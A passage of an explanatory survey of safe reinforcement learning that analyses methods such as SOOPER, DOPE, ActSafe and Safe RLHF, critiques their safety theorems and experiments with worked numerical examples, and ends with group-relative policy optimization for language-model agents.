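A simulated rollout ends as soon as the agent would have to switch to the fallback policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the return that the fallback policy would earn from there. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 before it triggers the switch, after which the fallback policy would earn an estimated 20, while a longer route earns 35 without a switch. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut is worth 25 and the longer route 35, so the agent learns to take the longer route. If the longer route earned only 22, the agent would learn to take the shortcut and switch.

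Ending the rollouts in this way turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard algorithms can solve without a Lagrange multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues let the rollouts continue past the switch, agents on a cart-pole task and a simulated race car kept incurring high costs, because nothing in training penalised relying on the fallback policy. When the rollouts ended at the switch, costs fell and the agents used the fallback policy less and less.

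### The safety theorem

Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected accumulated cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The theorem has five main assumptions:

1. The environment's random disturbances are independent and normally distributed, with a fixed variance.
2. Small changes in state or action have a limited effect on the next state, the reward and the cost, and the limits are known.
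3. The dynamics are smooth enough for a chosen kernel, with a known bound on their norm.
4. The fallback policy meets the budget in every environment that the agent initially considers possible. From every state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.
5. The real environment always lies within the model's error bars.

For a Gaussian process, the fifth assumption follows with high probability from the first and third, by a lemma like Fan and Li's. It fits better here because the environment's dynamics do not change with the policy.

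A second theorem bounds regret, the total return the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound is proportional to Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is the most information the agent's measurements could give about the dynamics. If Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

The safety proof requires the agent to keep following the fallback policy for the rest of the episode once it has switched. Under the rule as printed, the agent repeats the test at every step, so it could switch back.

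Even with a permanent switch, the proof has a gap when the environment is random. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred no cost so far and discounting is negligible. The fallback policy could finish the run at no cost, but the learning policy proposes an action that leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. From the bad state, even the fallback policy incurs a cost of 12, while from the good state it incurs none. The forecast cost is therefore 6, which is within the budget, so the action is allowed. If the agent reaches the bad state, it switches to the fallback policy and incurs 12. If it reaches the good state, it still has its whole budget and may take an action with a cost of 9.9. The expected cost is then (12 + 9.9)/2 = 10.95, which exceeds the budget even though the model is exact.

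The proof wrongly averages over the next states as if the agent made the same choice in all of them, but the agent switches to the fallback policy in unlucky states and uses the budget it has saved in lucky ones. This could be fixed by deducting from the budget the cost each action is expected to add to that of the fallback policy, much like the allowances of Chow and colleagues. The first action would then use 6 units of the budget, leaving too little for the second. The problem does not arise in a deterministic environment. Early in training, the penalties for uncertainty may make up for it, but they shrink as the model improves.

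### Averages, single runs and confidence

Calling an agent safe during training can mean that each policy's expected cost stays within the budget, which still allows occasional disastrous episodes. An agent that crashes in 5 percent of episodes could meet this condition and still crash about ten times in 200 training episodes.

Keeping every trajectory within the budget, which would rule out all ten crashes, is much harder. Sauté RL aims for this. Wendl and colleagues guarantee only that SOOPER's expected cost stays within the budget. SOOPER keeps a running total of costs, but its forecast is an average over random outcomes, so a run can still incur more cost than forecast after the switch.

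Either promise may hold only with high probability, and that probability can apply to a whole training run or to each episode separately. SOOPER's theorem covers the whole run. If its conclusion holds, then with δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of training runs keep the expected cost within the budget in every episode. In the remaining runs, the agent's model could be wrong and the agent could exceed the budget in many episodes. A 95 percent guarantee for each episode separately would be far weaker. If failures were independent, the chance of getting through 200 episodes without one would be 0.0035 percent.

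### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues implemented SOOPER with an ensemble of neural networks and used the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. They compared it with CRPO, with a Lagrangian method, and with SAILR, an earlier method that also ends simulated episodes when a backup policy has to intervene. All four started from the same pretrained policy. The fallback policies came from simulators that differed from the test environments. For example, the race car simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground.

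SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks, and on each it roughly matched or exceeded the reward of every other method that met the budget. It also met the budget on a cart-pole task with camera images as input, and on a Safety Gym navigation task with a fallback policy trained on 2 million recorded steps. Most of the reported costs are averages over 128 runs, with five repetitions of each experiment, so they are evidence about expected cost, and individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

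SOOPER met the budget on all the tasks even when Wendl and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise instead, and the fallback policies came from simulations without noise.

On hardware, the agent learned to drive a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times a second. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so harder crashes had higher costs. Over five repetitions, the trained agent earned roughly twice the reward of the fallback policy, and the measured costs stayed within the budget throughout. In five more repetitions, which used a fallback policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, the agent also improved on that policy within the budget.

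These results are unusually strong for learning on a real machine, but five training runs without a failure can't confirm a 95 percent guarantee. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent. Showing that it is below 5 percent would take 59 runs without a failure.

The starting policy also explains part of SOOPER's learning speed, as the initial safe trajectory may have for Fan and Li. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15. Two agents that learned from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes, even though one had SOOPER's fallback policy to keep it safe. An agent that started from the pretrained policy but had only a hand-written braking rule as its fallback met the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER. When Wendl and colleagues combined the switching test with CRPO, training was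 safe on every task but slower, which suggests that the test keeps training safe and that the simulated rollouts account for much of the speed.

### Other forms of prior knowledge

DOPE (Bura and colleagues) has the same kind of guarantee as SOOPER: with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. So do ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), which is designed for continuous states and actions, and Sampling-Based Safe RL (SBSRL; Vignola and colleagues). The four methods assume different prior knowledge.

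| Method | Safe behaviour | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| DOPE | One baseline policy, with a known expected cost below the budget | A finite table of states and actions |
| ActSafe | A set of policies that meet the budget | Smooth dynamics and normally distributed noise |
| SOOPER | One policy that meets the budget in every plausible environment and is cheap from every state | Smooth dynamics and normally distributed noise |
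| SBSRL | Some policy, which the agent need not know, that meets the budget with a margin in every plausible environment | An approximate model with a known error bound, and normally distributed noise |

#### DOPE

DOPE counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state at each time step. From these counts it estimates costs and transition probabilities, then adds a safety margin to the costs. One part of the margin is

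√( 2 ln(6SAHK/δ) / n ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, K is the number of episodes and n is the count. With 10 states, 3 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this part is still 0.63 after 100 visits, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. Another part covers errors in the transition probabilities, multiplied by H.

Margins of this size can stop an agent from exploring. Bura and colleagues implemented an earlier algorithm, OptPessLP, and found that it chose the baseline policy for long stretches. DOPE offsets this caution with optimism. It rewards the agent for taking actions it has rarely tried and plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow, while keeping the margin on cost to protect the constraint. In simulations, DOPE lost less reward than the earlier methods.

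The bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the baseline policy's cost. A baseline that uses nearly the whole budget leaves the agent little room to explore. DOPE also can't use experience in one state to predict what will happen in a similar one, so it does not extend to continuous states such as joint angles.

#### ActSafe

ActSafe makes such predictions with a Gaussian process. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task's reward. It considers only policies that meet the budget in the worst plausible environment and runs the one whose trajectory it is most uncertain about. After these episodes, it pursues reward under the same constraint. As and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe and, after a finite number of exploratory episodes, finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. But the number of episodes their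 theorem requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length.

The experiments used far fewer episodes. On a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the model's average prediction incurred some. ActSafe reached a lower final reward because it was more conservative.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. They considered it impractical to keep a randomly initialised network safe, so they gave each agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps, equal to 200 Safety Gym runs, in which violations did not count. Afterwards, over ten repetitions, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the other methods but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method. In a separate test with sparse rewards, it violated the constraint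 once on one of three navigation tasks. The warm-up would be acceptable under supervision or in a simulator, but these results do not show that the agent was safe from its first step.

#### Sampling-Based Safe RL

Vignola and colleagues sample environments at random instead of searching for the worst plausible one. They draw M versions of the environment from a Gaussian process and require the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget in each. If M is large enough, at least one version is probably close to the real environment, so a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in the real one. As data arrive, they clip every version to the current error bars.

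The theorem requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −D (B²/2 + φ) ) ),

where D is the number of state dimensions, B is the bound on the initial model's error, and φ grows as the match has to be closer. If B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, a system with three state dimensions needs about 10 million versions. The half-cheetah's 17 dimensions would need more than 10³⁷. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer versions are enough in practice. With fewer, however, the safety of the policy is an experimental finding that the theorem does not support.

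SBSRL also explores differently, requiring each trajectory to pass through at least a minimum amount of uncertainty, according to the average model. If the policy with the highest predicted return already does so, the agent runs it. If no safe policy reaches the minimum, the agent has learned enough and exploration ends. On the pendulum, SBSRL converged faster than ActSafe did with three or five purely exploratory episodes.

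With Gaussian processes, SBSRL met the constraint at every iteration on the pendulum and the cart-pole, over five repetitions. A version that enforced the constraint only in the average model violated it on both tasks. Vignola and colleagues then used neural networks to train a remote-controlled race car, starting from recorded driving data. Over three repetitions, the agent earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within the budget. Enforcing the constraint only on the average of the cost critics led to higher costs during training. These comparisons support accounting for uncertainty in the constraint, even with neural networks, where the theory no longer applies.

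### Assumptions that neural networks break

All three methods for continuous states depend on reliable error bars. In the neural versions, the error bars come from disagreement among networks, which has the same weakness as disagreement among COX-Q's critics. If the networks all make the same wrong prediction, SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty is close to zero where the agent most needs it. Engineers can rescale the error bars to match recorded outcomes, but this tests them only in situations that were recorded. ActSafe's neural version narrows the set of plausible environments further, to those modeled by the networks in its ensemble, none of which matches the real environment exactly.

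The theoretical weight on uncertainty is also too large to be practical. In SOOPER's theorem it is

w = C* γ (1 + √D) β / ( (1 − γ) σ ),

where C* is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's upper bound, β is the width of the error bars in standard deviations, and σ is the size of the random disturbances. With C* = 1, γ = 0.99, D = 17, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is about 10,000. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 10 to the predicted cost of every step, and an agent with a budget of 25 would hardly ever leave its fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues tried several weights on the cart-pole task. Larger ones made the agent meet the constraint more reliably, and smaller ones gave higher reward. Choosing the weight by experiment is reasonable, but it cuts the link to the probability 1 − δ.

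The forecast can also be too low because it comes from a learned cost critic. SOOPER avoids one cause of this bias because its fallback policy is fixed and so cannot adapt to the critic's errors. But the learning policy is trained on simulated rollouts that continue only while actions pass the test, so it can learn to favour actions that pass only because the critic underestimates their cost.

The assumption about the fallback policy is also hard to check. The fallback must incur little safety cost from every state, but a cautious policy learns mostly from states along its own route, and the agent uses the fallback in states that the fallback would have avoided. If it incurs more safety cost from some of these states than the best safe policy would, SOOPER may never reach that best policy. In that case, it converges to the best of the policies from which the fallback can still keep the agent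 within the safety budget. Engineers can measure whether the fallback meets the budget in the real environment only by running it there.

The theorems also assume that every episode ends with a reset to a fresh starting state. On a real robot, a person or another controller has to carry out these resets safely. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave learning without resets to future work.

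## How cost guidance differs from exploration bonuses

SOOPER uses one measure of uncertainty in two ways, as a reward for exploring in simulation and as a charge when it tests a real action. Many exploration methods use only the reward. They pay the agent an exploration bonus for visiting unfamiliar or poorly predicted states, so that it keeps trying new things even when the task seldom rewards it. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined reward as

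r_total(s, a) = r(s, a) + η b(s, a),

where r is the task's reward, b is the bonus and η is the bonus's weight.

### What the bonuses measure

The simplest bonus depends on N(s, a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s:

b = 1 / √N(s, a).

In a continuous space the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so a pseudo-count replaces the visit count N. A model assigns probabilities to the agent's observations, and the pseudo-count for an observation is high if its probability hardly rises after the model trains on it once more.

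Another bonus is the error of a network f that predicts the next state:

b = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖.

This error shrinks as the network learns, but only if the next state is predictable. Suppose a lamp beside the road is on (1) or off (0) at random. A network trained to minimise its squared error will predict 0.5 and be wrong by 0.5 every time, so the agent can earn the bonus forever by watching the lamp.

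Random network distillation avoids this problem by predicting something that isn't random. It uses a network g, whose random weights never change, and trains a second network p to reproduce g's output in the states the agent visits. The bonus is

b = ‖p(s′) − g(s′)‖².

Once p has been trained on enough examples of the lamp on and off, it can reproduce g's output for both, and the bonus disappears. In states unlike any in the training data, p's output usually differs from g's, and the bonus is high.

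Information gain measures what the agent learns about the environment's unknown parameters θ:

b = H[ p(θ) ] − H[ p(θ | s, a, s′) ].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the bonus is the fall in uncertainty after the agent observes s′. Suppose a robot has never passed a ledge and considers every probability of a violation there equally likely. The average bonus is 0.28 bits for its first trip, 0.06 bits for its eleventh if five of the first ten had violations, and 0.007 bits for its 101st if fifty of the first hundred did. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment.

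None of these bonuses measures harm. Information gain depends on how uncertain an outcome is, not how bad it is, so the figures for the ledge would be the same if the robot were tossing a coin of unknown bias.

Empowerment, a bonus for states in which the agent's actions strongly influence what happens next, comes somewhat closer to cost guidance. A robot lying on its back has little influence, so the bonus would discourage falling over. But it would not discourage speeding through a crowd, because a speeding car has plenty of influence.

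### A third route

In the earlier example, the short route has a return of 6 and an expected cost of 0.2, and the long route has a return of 2 and no cost. Suppose we add a third route, which passes a ledge and which the robot has never taken, with a return of 4 and an expected cost of 0.5. The robot gets a bonus of 6/√n the nth time it takes a route. It has taken the other two routes so often that their bonuses are negligible, and it predicts all three returns correctly.

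| Visit | Bonus | Return plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The third route scores higher than the short route's 6 for the first eight visits. Those visits cause four violations on average, compared with 1.6 for eight trips along the short route, and lose 16 units of task return. The agent then goes back to the short route because its reward doesn't reflect the danger on either route.

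With a cost budget of 0.1 and correct cost predictions, the agent would avoid the third route. The multiplier λ = 20 enforces this budget on the first two routes. At that value, the third route is worth 4 + 6 − 20 × 0.5 = 0 on the first visit, while each of the others is worth 2.

With a looser budget of 0.25, the agent can take the third route in one run out of six and the short route in the others. The bonus still leads it to take the third route eight times, but over about 48 runs, so the expected number of violations there is still four.

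Both budget examples assume that the agent can predict the costs, but it has no data about a ledge it has never visited. If its cost critic initially predicts 0, a λ of 20 subtracts nothing and the agent visits the ledge. Suppose that each trip causes either one violation or none, with equal probability, and that the critic predicts the average cost of past trips. The agent then abandons the route after its first violation, unless its first four trips were all safe. Cost guidance usually reduces the violations from four to one, but can't prevent the first. If the critic initially predicts 1, the first visit is worth 4 + 6 − 20 = −10 and the agent never goes. It would avoid a harmless ledge for the same reason, and never learn that it was safe.

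### Does a bonus lead to useful information?

If the third route's return is always the same, the agent learns it in one visit, but the bonus still leads it to make seven more. Those seven visits teach it nothing new about the return, which makes the violations harder to accept.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask whether the policy that earns the most bonus also gathers the most information. They consider one policy a better explorer than another if the experience it gathers could be used to imitate the other's experience, but not vice versa.

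Their main example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. If it chooses inspection, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display turns off. If it chooses play, the display stays on and responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from watching it and can simulate it after choosing inspection. An agent in play mode can't find out that the alarm will never ring, because an alarm that hasn't rung yet may still ring later. Inspection is therefore the better way to explore.

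A count bonus favours play because the display keeps producing varied observations. For any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the specified count bonus skips inspection. A bonus for surprising observations also favours play. Empowerment does too, because the buttons control the display.

In any finite run, or with any discount factor below 1, information gain favours inspection over play. But in an endless run without discounting, every policy has an expected total gain of two bits, so the bonus no longer distinguishes inspection from play. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total does reward every improvement in exploration if the agent considers only finitely many possible environments and gives each a positive probability.

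Bonuses based on how far the agent's beliefs move can fail even where information gain succeeds. In another example, one policy reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals only three of them, one at a time. Two such bonuses rank the second policy higher when the discount factor is at least 0.9, because several small changes in belief can add up to more movement than one large change.

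These results concern policies that maximise each bonus exactly, so they do not show how often a learning agent would make the same mistakes. The examples also have no safety cost. If they had one, better exploration could be more dangerous, since going over a ledge may be the most reliable way for an agent to locate its edge. But a poorly chosen bonus could also expose a robot to danger while the robot learns little.

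### Comparing bonuses and costs

| | Exploration bonus | Safety cost with a budget |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Unfamiliarity, prediction error or information | Harm, or closeness to harm |
| After many visits | Usually fades | Stays the same |
| Effect on the best final policy | None if the bonus fades completely | Rules out policies that exceed the budget |
| Weight | Usually fixed or reduced on a schedule | Often adjusted to the measured cost |
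| Unknown states | Attractive | Depends on how the agent predicts cost |

The third route is as dangerous on the thousandth trip as on the first, so its cost should not fade. SOOPER's penalty shrinks as data accumulate because the agent becomes less uncertain about the cost.

A bonus that doesn't fade can change the final policy. Suppose the third route passes the flashing lamp, and the prediction error there adds a bonus of 3 on every trip. The route's total stays at 7, and the agent never returns to the short route. Over 1,000 runs, this causes about 500 violations, compared with 200 on the short route.

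Even a fading bonus can have lasting effects while the agent learns. In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) point out that the agent's estimate of Q still contains old bonuses after the bonuses themselves have shrunk. As a result, agents explore too much and may move back and forth between neighbouring states. Morere and Ramos therefore learn two separate functions, Q for the task's reward and U for the bonus, and choose actions by

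Q(s, a) + κ U(s, a).

Setting κ to zero stops the exploration immediately, without relearning. Methods with a separate cost critic have the same advantage, because changing λ doesn't require retraining either critic.

Some additions to the reward never change the best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard case, potential-based shaping, in which the agent receives

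γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

at each step for some fixed function Φ of the state. Without discounting, these additions cancel along a run and leave only Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If all three routes begin and end in the same places, each gains the same amount, whatever the value of Φ beside the ledges. Shaping can therefore make learning faster, but it can't make a safer route preferable to a more rewarding one. A cost budget is useful because it does change which policy is best.

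The difference in weights is mostly convention. Caron and colleagues note that a weighted bonus can also be seen as the solution to a constrained problem in which the accumulated bonus must reach a minimum. The bonus's weight would then be the multiplier for a lower limit on exploration, just as λ is the multiplier for an upper limit on cost.

SAC-Lagrangian can adjust both kinds of weight. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as

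max over π, min over α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, of f(π) − α e(π) − β g(π).

Here f is the predicted return, e is how far the policy's randomness falls below a required minimum, and g is the predicted cost minus the budget. The weight α rises when the policy is not random enough, and β rises when its predicted cost exceeds the budget. Engineers usually find it easier to say how many collisions per run are acceptable than how random a policy should be.

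Cost guidance can draw an agent toward unknown states rather than make it cautious about them. ORAC's low estimate of cost, for example, can make an unfamiliar action attractive, much as an exploration bonus does.

### Would a negative reward for harm do the same job?

A designer could leave out the budget and simply subtract a penalty w for each unit of cost. The agent would then maximise R(π) − wJ(π). The Lagrangian with λ fixed at w is

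R(π) − w ( J(π) − d ) = R(π) − wJ(π) + wd.

The last term is the same for every policy, so the two objectives have the same best policy. For a fixed weight, a negative reward therefore has exactly the same effect.

Subtracting the cost of harm from the reward is the better choice if harm has a known price. If the reward is profit and each violation costs 15 to repair, the designer should subtract 15 per violation and let the agent learn how many are worth paying for.

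But a designer who has a cost limit instead of a penalty weight must find the weight that meets the limit, and that weight depends on returns and costs the agent has yet to learn. In the two-route example, the weight is 20. If the short route's return were 8, an agent with a penalty weight of 20 would take that route on every run and incur twice the budget of 0.1. The right weight would then be (8 − 2)/0.2 = 30, although the budget hasn't changed. The Lagrangian method would find the new weight by adjusting λ.

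Even the right weight isn't always enough to determine the right mixture of routes. With a penalty of exactly 20, the agent is indifferent between the two original routes, so it also needs the limit to choose how to mix them.

An exploration bonus makes the penalty harder to choose. If the agent knows the costs, a penalty of 4 reduces its visits to the third route from eight to three, and a penalty above 13.3 prevents them entirely. If the designer then doubles the bonus to 12/√n, the penalty has to be above 28 to prevent them. Increasing the bonus to speed up learning could therefore make the agent less safe if the penalty isn't changed. With a budget, the acceptable cost would stay the same, although λ might take some time to reach its new value.

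### A constraint on curiosity

The weight on the bonus is hard to choose even when safety isn't a concern. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that a bonus from random network distillation greatly improved an agent's score in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare. But in *James Bond*, an agent trained only on the game's score did much better than one with the bonus. Designers commonly choose the weight by trial and error and keep it fixed, although an agent may need less exploration once it has found some reward.

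Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, adjusts the weight with a constraint. It looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that earn as much task reward as possible:

maximise J_E+I(π) subject to J_E(π) = max over π′ of J_E(π′),

where J_E is the expected return from the task and J_E+I is the expected return with the bonus included.

The maximum on the right is unknown in advance, so EIPO estimates it with the return of a second policy trained on the task's reward alone. The first policy learns from the reward (1 + α) r + b. If it earns less task reward than the second policy, α rises, which reduces the bonus's relative weight, and if it earns more, α falls. The two policies take turns collecting data, and each also learns from the other's data, so the update limits how far the policies can differ.

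In the three-route example, the first policy would begin by taking the third route, for a task return of 4, while the second would take the short route, for a return of 6. The multiplier α would therefore rise. At α = 2, the first visit to the third route is worth 3 × 4 + 6 = 18, the same as the short route's 3 × 6. When α is above 2, the agent never takes the third route.

This apparent safety improvement happens only because the third route has a low return. If the route returned 7, both policies would take it and still satisfy the constraint, however many safety violations the route caused. Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games and report consistent improvements in score. EIPO's constraint has the same mathematical form as a cost budget, but it keeps the exploration bonus from reducing the task's reward and doesn't limit safety violations.

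### Exploring for reward inside a safe region

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) uses a bonus and a safety constraint one after the other. The agent moves on a finite grid with known, deterministic transitions, but it has to learn the reward and safety value of each state. The safety value must stay above a threshold h at every step, so the constraint applies to single states instead of accumulated cost.

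The agent starts from a few states that it knows to be safe. Two Gaussian processes predict the reward and the safety value elsewhere. A new state s passes the safety test if some state s′ in the safe region satisfies

l(s′) − L · D(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l is the lower bound on the safety value, D is the distance between the states, and L limits how fast safety can change with distance. If l = 0.9, L = 0.2 per cell and h = 0.5, states up to two cells away pass. The agent must also be able to reach the new state safely and get back, so that it doesn't trap itself among unsafe states.

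In the first stage, the agent visits safe states whose safety value is most uncertain and which might help it extend the known safe region. In the second stage, it explores for reward, using the predicted reward plus a multiple of its standard deviation. That multiple is an exploration bonus, but the agent can collect it only inside the region already known to be safe. The agent would not take the third route until the first stage had shown it to be safe, however large the bonus was.

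Mapping the whole safe region can waste time if the best rewards are close by, so Wachi and Sui let the agent stop early. The agent plans with low reward estimates for states inside the known safe region and high estimates for states outside it that might be safe. If the best plan still stays inside, expanding the region further isn't worthwhile.

They tested the method on a map of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe. The two-stage agent earned 49 percent as much reward as an agent that knew all the rewards and slopes beforehand, and 78 percent as much with early stopping. A variant that also considered how likely each unexplored state was to be safe earned 81 percent. An earlier method that only expanded the safe region earned 34 percent.

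No agent took an unsafe action, including the comparison agents, so the test supports early stopping but can't show whether a bonus increases violations. Wachi and Sui prove that their agent stays safe with high probability, given a known L and the usual assumptions about the kernel.

### A safe guide

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues use a bonus to prepare an agent for tasks it doesn't know yet. They first train a policy called the guide in a simulator or laboratory, where safety violations are acceptable. The guide has a cost budget but no task reward. It earns one bonus for the expected distance between its current state and the next, and another for acting unpredictably.

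The distance bonus measures movement rather than novelty, so a robot driving in circles at full speed would earn it on every step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus does not explicitly promote exploration, but they found that longer steps and more varied actions helped the robot cover more ground.

When the real task begins, a second policy, the student, starts to learn it. In the more successful version, the student controls the robot until the first violation in a run, then the guide takes over for the rest of the run. The student also receives a reward for actions that the guide would be likely to take. The weight on this reward is the same β that penalises cost, so as the student's policy becomes safer, it imitates the guide less and is freer to pursue the task.

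Yang and colleagues prove that any policy safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task, provided that the cost depends on the guide's observations in the same way in both and the real budget is at least as large. Safe here means that the expected cost is within the budget. The switching rule can't prevent the first violation of a run, because that violation triggers it. A robot would get help only after putting a wheel over the ledge, and that delay may be acceptable if the result is a light bump but not if it is a fatal fall.

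On three Safety Gym navigation tasks, with ten repetitions each, this version stayed within the budget throughout training on the real task. The only other method to do so used an expert policy already trained for that task. When the student gathered all the data itself, it exceeded the budget early in training. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian did too, even when they were first trained on the distance bonus.

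Yang and colleagues also trained a guide without the distance bonus, rewarding it only for acting unpredictably. Both guides allowed the student to collect data safely, but the one with the bonus explored a larger area and helped the student find a good policy with fewer interactions. However, both guides had learned under a cost constraint, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many violations the guides caused during their own training, when a bonus could have done the most harm.

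In the COX-Q ablation on running tasks, optimistic exploration raised the safety cost during training, although it changed how the agent chose actions, not the reward. To measure the effect of a bonus itself, researchers would have to train agents that differ only in whether they receive the bonus, without a guide or a safe region, and count every violation from the first step.

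## Whole-trajectory safety scores in training language-model agents

A language model can also be a reinforcement learning agent. Its state is the text so far, and its actions are the words it writes. Some of those words are tool calls, which are commands for a program to do something, such as search the web or delete a file. The program adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. A trajectory runs from the user's request to the final answer.

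Designers assess an agent's actions with fixed rules or with a second model that reads what the agent did, because no sensor measures the harm done by an email or a deleted file. Whether an action is harmful often depends on context, since deleting files is harmless if the user wanted them gone. The second model therefore often reads the whole trajectory and gives a single score at the end.

### A separate cost model for harm

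Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. Such comparisons can mix judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes conflict. For example, refusing to help with a crime is harmless but unhelpful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

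The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model C, using the kind of Bradley-Terry comparison described earlier for control tasks. Safe responses should score below 0 and harmful ones above. For a prompt x and a response y, the problem is

maximise E[ R(y, x) ] subject to E[ C(y, x) ] + m ≤ 0,

where m is an adjustable margin. Safety is a constraint here, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces it. Dai and colleagues first wanted every response to score at most 0, but they settled for a limit on the average because the stricter condition was hard to guarantee.

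Averaging is riskier here than in an ordinary CMDP because the costs can be negative, so very harmless responses can offset a very harmful one. With m = 0, for example, nine responses that score −1 and one harmful response that scores 8 average −0.1, which satisfies the constraint.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training data. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning.

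### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) objected to both the cost model and the multiplier. A ranking must place one response above another even when both are harmless, and the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. Five responses give five labels but ten comparisons, and twenty responses give 190 comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and make the model score a harmless response as unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model also reacted to alarming words, rating as unsafe a reply that told a novelist nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

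Their own cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. It gives each response a cost between 0 and 1. They also replace the multiplier with a fixed weight λ on any excess over the limit d:

maximise R(π) − λ max( 0, J(π) − d ).

In the two-route example with a budget of 0.1, any λ above 20 now gives the right mixture, because the objective rises with the probability of taking the short route up to one half, then falls. The designer no longer needs the exact weight, but still has to choose one that is large enough.

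A theorem states that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can take. (If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ has to be twice as large.) With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate weight chosen by experiment, so "certifiable" overstates what is guaranteed for the trained model. The constraint also applies only to the average response.

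Human judges compared the new model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They found the new model's response less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, with 40 ties. They found the new model's response more helpful in 602 cases and Safe RLHF's in 503. On 120 unfamiliar jailbreaks, the new model gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the new method's own cost model apparently scored these responses, and the new model had been trained to score well on it. The human comparison is better evidence, although it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the penalty.

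### Group-relative policy optimization

A chat response is a single answer, while an agent may make many tool calls before anyone scores it. A popular way to learn from such late scores is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call the dominant method without a critic for fine-tuning language models. The model attempts the same task G times, and each trajectory's score Rᵢ is compared with the rest of the group:

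Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G) ) / std(R₁, …, R_G).

Training raises the probability of the words in trajectories with a positive advantage Aᵢ and lowers the probability of those in trajectories with a negative advantage. It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

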